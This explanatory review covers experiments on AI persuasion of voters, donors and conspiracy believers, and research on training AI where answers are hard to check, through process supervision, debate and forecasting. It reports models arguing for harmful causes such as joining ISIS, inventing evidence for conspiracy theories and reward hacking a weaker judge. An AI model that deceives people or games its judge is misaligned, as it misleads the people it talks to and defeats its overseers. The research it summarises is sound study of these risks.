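Older results gave little cause for alarm. In 2023 Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with about 54,000 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI and human communicators had about the same influence on people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less influence on their intentions.

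### What makes a model persuasive

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were much larger. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation changed people's opinions more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

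The researchers varied several things at once to see how much each added.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose where the researchers did the final training themselves; no clear pattern in companies' own models |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
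| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly by chance | 4.9 percentage points more accurate claims |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | No separate figure |

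A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how developers finished training it. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from using 100 times as much computing power.

The second model in the table is a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the persuasive model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles the method Barnes described in 2021. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points on the leading companies' models. Quick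 feedback does make persuasion easier to improve, which is a premise of the argument for changing the order, but the gains were modest for models that were already persuasive.

Information about the user helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some cases their age, ideology and party, but no version added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no statistically clear benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to individual readers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction. The interaction result conflicts with the larger experiments, although there may be a benefit that only a very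 large sample would reveal.

The researchers tested eight instructions for the models, including to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values and ask about personal experiences. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

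Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose, probably because a model that has to produce many claims quickly makes more mistakes. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points and produce 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

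This is another case of dual use, since developers can't remove a model's ability to supply facts without also making research assistants worse. They have more control over accuracy. Training on successful conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the revised version of the paper on the contest with champion debaters, and it covers much more than debating. It describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in writing, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. All effects are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

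| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's ability separately, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

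Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. It normally answered within a second and wrote about 290 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants enjoyed talking to the slower AI less, but their ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. The AI's advantage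 therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can deliver.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The company had collected for the charity for seven years. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

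A fraudster could use the same skill, but here it raised money for a children's charity, which most people would consider good. The contest shows how effective AI is at getting people to act, but not whether the action benefits anyone.

All four contests gave AI an advantage, because the human persuaders had to type and couldn't paste in prepared answers. They were also talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of the experts in the table at persuading someone who already trusts them. The results also don't show how AI compares with people talking face to face.

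### Voters and political action

An opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After three rounds of messages, support for the AI's candidate had risen by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

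The AI had more influence on people who opposed its candidate than on existing supporters. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. These effects were roughly four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The same team found larger effects elsewhere. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, whereas few people have firm views on psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI persuasion is likely to matter most in local elections and referendums on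 unfamiliar subjects.

Facts again contributed to the effect, which fell by more than half in Canada when the researchers stopped the AI from citing them. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, and most of the models' claims were accurate, but in every country the models made more false claims when supporting right-leaning candidates. One campaign's chatbot could therefore be less accurate than its opponent's even if both were given the same instructions.

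Changing what people do is a different task from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and farm animals. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, conversations averaging about five turns raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and other methods of persuasion, the increase was 19.7 points.

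In the first experiment, the conversations' effects on opinions and on signatures were practically uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Of eight methods, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of methods, which let the model choose among emotional appeals, practical plans, small commitments and others, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had.

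Experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss the effect a campaign often wants most, which is getting its own supporters to act. They may also overstate how much a rule about accuracy would help, because such a rule limits a chatbot that argues with facts but has less effect on one that asks a sympathetic person exactly when she plans to sign.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

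*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the first well-known result on false beliefs, which was encouraging. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their reasons with a chatbot that answered them with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect was still present two months later, although many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events that were still developing.

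On this evidence, an epistemic tool might need to be persuasive, because a fact-checker that finds the right answer is not much use if it can't convince anyone. But the 2024 experiment only tested an AI that argued against conspiracy theories, so it couldn't show whether the truth of the arguments mattered.

Costello and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them, using 3,996 Americans who each named a theory they were unsure about. Their uncertainty matters because someone who is already 95% convinced can move a long way down the scale but hardly any further up. GPT-4o was about equally successful at promoting and debunking the theories, and so was a version whose safeguards had been removed by further training. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to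 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

The researchers then had a second AI conversation correct the false claims, and that participant's confidence fell to 10%. In the experiment without safeguards, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than at the start. This is encouraging for defensive tools, but it shows only that a correction works immediately after the lie, and someone running a real deception campaign wouldn't arrange for one.

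Debunking also produced large changes in belief more often. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the theory more often produced small increases in belief.

Debunking had a larger advantage over promotion in what people were willing to say publicly than in what they believed. In the last of the four experiments, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by about 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by about 22. The models that succeeded in promoting the theories increased supportive posts by less than 9 points. People may be more careful about what they publish than about what they believe, since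 sharing something false can damage their reputation. No one published these posts, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

Comparisons of how well AI persuades people of true and false claims depend on which claims researchers choose. In 2024 Google DeepMind's evaluations of dangerous capabilities included a test called "web of lies", in which a model tried to convince people of the wrong answer to a factual question. Many people already know something about the answer, which makes the wrong one harder to defend. They have less knowledge with which to check an AI's claims about an obscure conspiracy theory. This may help explain why *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports an advantage for true claims in conversation, while Costello and colleagues found none on average.

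People are poor at noticing false claims during a conversation. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims and asked participants whether the other party had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no connection with how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

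Requiring the AI to be accurate gives the truth an advantage it doesn't get from listeners. When Costello and colleagues required GPT-4o to be accurate, the share of its claims in support of conspiracy theories that were plainly false fell from about 23% to 6%. In about 15% of conversations, it also failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead as it laid out the facts.

The model could still mislead people to some extent by choosing which true facts to mention. In the experiments without the requirement, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points. A tool that checks claims one at a time would pass most of what the AI said in those conversations, so a useful defence also has to detect what a persuader leaves out.

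These experiments don't support treating all persuasive AI as harmful. A developer who held back every persuasive system would also hold back the most effective known way of talking people out of conspiracy theories. But building persuasive systems and assuming that true claims will persuade people more than false ones would be even riskier, since most of the advantage of true claims came from the instructions and safeguards that developers chose.

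### Which models agree to argue for harmful causes

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. The researchers gave models 600 positions to argue for, from "Cake is better than pie" to kidnapping people for ransom. Another model played the person to be persuaded, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Because no real person took part, the researchers could test positions that would be unethical to try on the public.

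Many leading models agreed to argue for dangerous positions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS. Claude models were more cautious, but Claude 4 Opus still tried to persuade the user in around 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of clearly harmful requests, depending on the subject, and almost none after the researchers trained it on harmful examples. After the researchers reported the results to Google, the next version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions.

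In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues tested newer models on real people and judged attempts the same way. They told each model to promote the participant's conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 |
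| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to argue for the theory but usually argued against it, so people who talked to it came away less convinced. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had complied 97% of the time. A company can therefore build a very capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three results show that companies don't always do so. One test isn't enough to judge a developer. Despite the figure for Claude here, Claude models were among the more cautious in 2025, when the positions and instructions were different.

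The table also adds a little support to Rand's remark about lies. Of the three models that complied, Claude told the fewest lies and had the largest effect, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Safeguards of this kind protect people against those who use a company's model without modifying it, but they protect much less against anyone who can retrain a model, as the results for the altered GPT-4o show.

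### How much this matters outside an experiment

Sceptics who accept all these results can still doubt that AI persuasion will change much, partly because the effects fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer clearly more generous when they received another £1.

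An effect that lasts a few weeks can still decide an election, since a campaign can hold its conversations just before the vote. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but nobody has shown this. Fading gives more reason to doubt that AI persuasion could slowly change what a whole society believes, which is what worried Christiano and Barnes.

A second reason for doubt is that the participants were paid. A typical conversation in the policy contests lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot in their own time, and those who would may already be interested in politics and harder to persuade. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear from the other side and can ignore whatever they like.

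The political scientist Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion. One post may reach a hundred people and another ten million, but one message is seldom more than a few times as persuasive as another. The petition experiments fit this view. All eight methods of persuasion worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage at all.

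Suppose an advert moves each person who sees it by 0.75 points and a conversation with an AI moves each person by 3, which matches the fourfold difference in the American election experiment. A campaign could show the advert to a million people or invite the same million to talk to its chatbot. The chatbot would produce more total movement only if over 25% of them accepted. If 2% did, the conversations would produce 60,000 points of movement in total, compared with 750,000 from the advert. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise its total only to 120,000.

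The argument about exposure becomes a reason for concern once cost is considered. Canvassers in the fundraising experiment earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £23. Canvassers usually earn less, but even at a quarter of that rate, few campaigns could afford to talk to every voter. Software can hold a million conversations at once. An AI only as persuasive as an average volunteer could therefore have more influence than a far more persuasive one that few people talk to, and AI became as persuasive as ordinary people in 2023.

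If exposure is what matters, slowing further gains in persuasive skill would achieve relatively little. Limits on automated accounts and bulk messaging would do more, because they reduce how many people a persuader can reach, but they would not affect the assistants that people choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these chatbots could favour one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

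## Experiments on training AI when answers are hard to check

A developer training an AI system to give good pension advice can't wait thirty years to learn which answers to reward. The easiest substitute is to ask people whether an answer seems good, but this has a serious flaw. Researchers have tried four other methods: judging the steps of the reasoning, having two AIs argue before a judge, training on past events that the model has never heard of, and scoring forecasts before the events happen.

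### What training on approval rewards

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 70% of its answers are correct, they approve 69% of all its answers (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The model then tries a more confident style. Only 60% of its answers are now correct, but reviewers approve 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so approval rises to 81%. Training on approval will therefore favour the confident style, even though it produces more wrong answers.

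Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's ratings encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers. Kenton and Janzer's team also show this process in their own experiment, in which they trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems and let a weaker model decide which solutions to reward. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning what the judge would accept, a problem called reward hacking. People are probably no more reliable as judges on subjects they don't know well, since participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when an AI was making things up.

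### Judging the steps

Ought's procedure for reviewing scientific literature shows how process-based training could avoid this problem. Someone who asks whether iron supplements would help her can't quickly check the answer, because she would have to take them for months and still wouldn't know how she would have felt without them. But a reviewer can check within minutes whether the system was right to accept or discard a study. If no study was good enough, Ought would have the system loosen the question and search again. People could show the system how to split up a new question as well as how to do each step, so the developer wouldn't have to plan every review in advance.

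Small errors add up in such a system. If 98% of its judgements are correct and a review needs 40 of them, it will get all 40 right only about 45% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A review can also be misleading even when every step is done correctly, for instance if researchers never published the trials in which iron had no effect.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training for language models. They used primary-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Some versions of their model learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. Each version then produced 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose among them either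 by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model's scores. They trained one reward model on whether final answers were right and another on the judgements of people who had marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
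| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome-based training produced nearly as many right answers with much less labelling. But those answers more often came from faulty reasoning, which matters a good deal in an adviser whose reasoning people want to reuse. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, as they come from 200 problems per model. The 12.4% could be as low as 2% or as high as 23%, depending on how the researchers treated disagreements between checkers.

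Surprisingly, the fourth row shows that a reward model trained only on final answers was nearly as good at avoiding faulty reasoning as one trained on steps. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to the problems they used. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to the right number, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps are right. On a yes-or-no question about policy, however, bad reasoning gives the right answer about half the time.

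In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process-based training, on harder problems from mathematics competitions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how they used people's judgements of every step to train a model to check solutions. It performed about 8% better than checkers trained on final answers. With its help, the system solved 78.2% of the test problems, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). But the human judgements took a lot of paid work.

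Researchers have since found cheaper ways to label steps, several of which *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews. One method has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, for example, the last step of the partial solution gets a score of 0.75. Another method uses software that checks formal proofs. Both depend on something a computer can verify, so process-based training has come to rely more on checkable answers as it has become cheaper. Neither method can label the steps of an argument about pensions.

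Researchers have made some progress outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to check each step of a laboratory procedure in biology, and mentions similar work in medicine and other sciences. *PRO-Step* (2026) is closer to Ought's literature review, because its checker judges both whether a step is logical and whether the documents the system found support it. The paper also notes that most research on judging steps is still about formal reasoning.

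A model that checks steps can also make mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that systems trained mainly to score well with such a checker can exploit those mistakes without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same problem and instead uses fixed rules that a program can apply to each step. This is safer, but it again limits training to tasks for which someone can write the rules.

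Splitting up a task may also help the people who use the finished tool. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), participants felt more confident about checking an AI's analysis when it worked in small steps. One participant felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected each step. This is reassuring only if the inspections were good, since more confidence doesn't always mean fewer missed errors.

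### Process and outcome accountability among human forecasters

Psychologists have run a similar comparison on people. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone took the same 90-minute forecasting course. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their process, or both equally.

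Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often, reading news stories and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was without seeing the forecast.

When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. Lower scores are better, and this version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those given earlier for AI systems. For individuals, the difference between the outcome and process groups was small, and it disappeared on one of the two measures of accuracy. The difference was larger on later questions, as one would expect if people were learning from their results. A group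 that wasn't accountable for anything did worse still, but the researchers had recruited it separately, so that comparison is less reliable.

The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their predictions after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. Whichever group the explanation came from, 85% of these changes made the prediction more accurate. But the people who wrote the most persuasive explanations weren't the best forecasters, so a developer who rewarded an AI for explanations that experts find useful could also get more persuasive explanations but less accurate forecasts.

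The experiment also shows how a proxy can weaken when people are rewarded for it. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to follow them was the least accurate.

The results favour judging people by outcomes where clear outcomes exist. Participants got an accuracy score about three times a month, but nobody could provide such frequent scores for advice on the next thirty years. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that better guidelines might have changed the result.

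### How Ought's bet has fared

In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were ahead, because most of the world's software used little machine learning. It knew this lead might not last, but hoped impressive results from process-based training might change researchers' habits.

The most impressive results came from outcome-based training instead. In the version that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024, the model tries the same question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as highly successful at teaching models to reason about coding and exam-style questions. These "reasoning models" write out long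 workings before they answer, but training rewards only the final answer.

Ought's prediction that process-based training would compete with outcome-based training has therefore mostly failed on tasks with checkable answers. The question is still open for the hard-to-check tasks Ought cared about most, because they provide no outcomes to train on and process-based training has seldom been tried on them at scale. Ought's prediction that most systems would fall somewhere between the two approaches has held up better. Its example was a question-answering system that keeps separate steps for searching and summarising but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answer. Some of the newest forecasting systems learn to search in much the same way.

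### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for different answers while a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method should reward honesty if a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", where a single AI argues for one answer, often a wrong one that the researchers have assigned to it. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on approval and has the same weakness. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

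In early trials, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, since they could quote the relevant passages. The benefit was smaller or absent when the judge could see everything. An adviser on pensions would often be in the second situation, because all the evidence is public and the difficulty is interpreting it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 judges who weren't experts in the subjects. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about each of ten scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

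Before the debate, 41.3% of people picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that difference could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped, but the judges were still wrong very often, since guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups combined their answers in a weighted vote. On related questions the AIs hadn't debated, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to these questions, but they give a *p*-value of 1.0 for the increase, so it doesn't support their claim.

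AI judges benefited less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single consultant lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. In both studies, people judged better after hearing both sides, but the results differ on whether AI can replace them as the judge.

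In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy of that model criticise the solution and a weaker model judge it. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic made the judge 7 to 16 points better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where it didn't help, the judge mostly treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarise.

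Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition suggests a useful test. Before relying on debate, a developer can check whether the critic is better than the judge on questions with known answers. The developer would then have to assume that the result also holds for questions about long-term policy.

Kenton and colleagues used debate for training in the same mathematics experiment in which the single model had learned to fool its judge. A critic, played by the same model, argued that each solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it had without a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained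 it on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training without the correct answers.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it briefly. The solver cheated sooner with a weaker judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

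Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The AI's advantage in the contest with human debaters also depended largely on how much it could write. The limit fixed the problem here, but 150 words may be too few to explain what is wrong with an argument about a complicated policy question.

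### Events the model has never heard of

With forecasting, developers can use real outcomes without waiting for them. In late 2025, for example, a developer can ask a model whose training data end in 2024 to predict events in the first half of 2025 and score the answers immediately.

Chandak and colleagues automated the whole process. They had one AI model write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A typical question, though from an article published after that period, is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A second model removed questions that were vague, that the article didn't clearly answer or that gave away the result, leaving 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 questions.

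Over 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks still contained the answer in their wording. When the researchers trained a model without removing these hints, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints instead of reasoning about the future. They also let the model read only articles published at least a month before each event was settled, and took them from a fixed archive because search engines can return pages that were updated later.

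The reward needed some thought as well. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, it gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly (*q* = *p*), and is then *p*². On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward is only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for giving no real answer. Models trained this way replied "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best value of *q*. The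 share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%. Rewarding correct answers alone made the models badly overconfident.

The researchers tested the finished model, OpenForecaster, on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets it hadn't trained on. OpenForecaster has only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it got a better Brier score than a general model with 120 billion. Several larger models still answered more questions correctly.

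Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, also improved a model's Brier score by 27% by training it on real events, and it overtook a model seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model also ran its own searches during training, on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its only reward was for the final forecast, yet it learned to search less, from 3.8 attempts per question to 2.25, and its stated probabilities became more reliable. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. The scores are nearly equal, but the smaller model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

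Any fixed set of forecasting questions goes out of date once newer models are trained on text about the events. But developers can write new questions from newer articles, as *AlphaBet* (2026) did by running the OpenForecaster recipe on events up to February 2026.

For a funder, this is the most encouraging of the four methods, since it turns old newspapers into training data for an epistemic tool and has little obvious use in persuasion. Its weakness is the short horizon. A model given articles from a month before an event learns to forecast a month ahead. Training a model this way to forecast 20 years ahead would require one trained on nothing from the last 20 years. The method is also limited to questions that have short, definite answers and concern things newspapers report. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts, which are closer to what a minister would read, because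 it is unclear how to grade them.

### Scoring forecasts before the event

For longer horizons, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a country will leave a treaty by 2040 and a 55% chance that it won't. Someone who paid 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the country leaves by then, and 55p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, would spend £1.15 and collect £1, losing 15p either way. Researchers can use the size of this guaranteed loss to measure the inconsistency without waiting until 2040.

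Training on short-range news questions made OpenForecaster's predictions about events up to 2028 more consistent, by 44% on one measure of consistency and 19% on another. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work which found that consistent models tend to be more accurate. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening is consistent even if the right figures are 10% and 90%.

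A cruder check is whether a model's answers to the same question agree. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several training methods that need no known answer, including one that rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. This can work when the model's wrong answers vary and its right answers agree. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the method rewards that mistake.

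Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose comparing forecasters with one another instead, which gives everyone feedback within days. In reciprocal scoring, their method, organisers randomly divide people with excellent records into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team's median forecast for the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years is 4%, a member of the other team who predicted 3% scores much better than one who predicted 20%.

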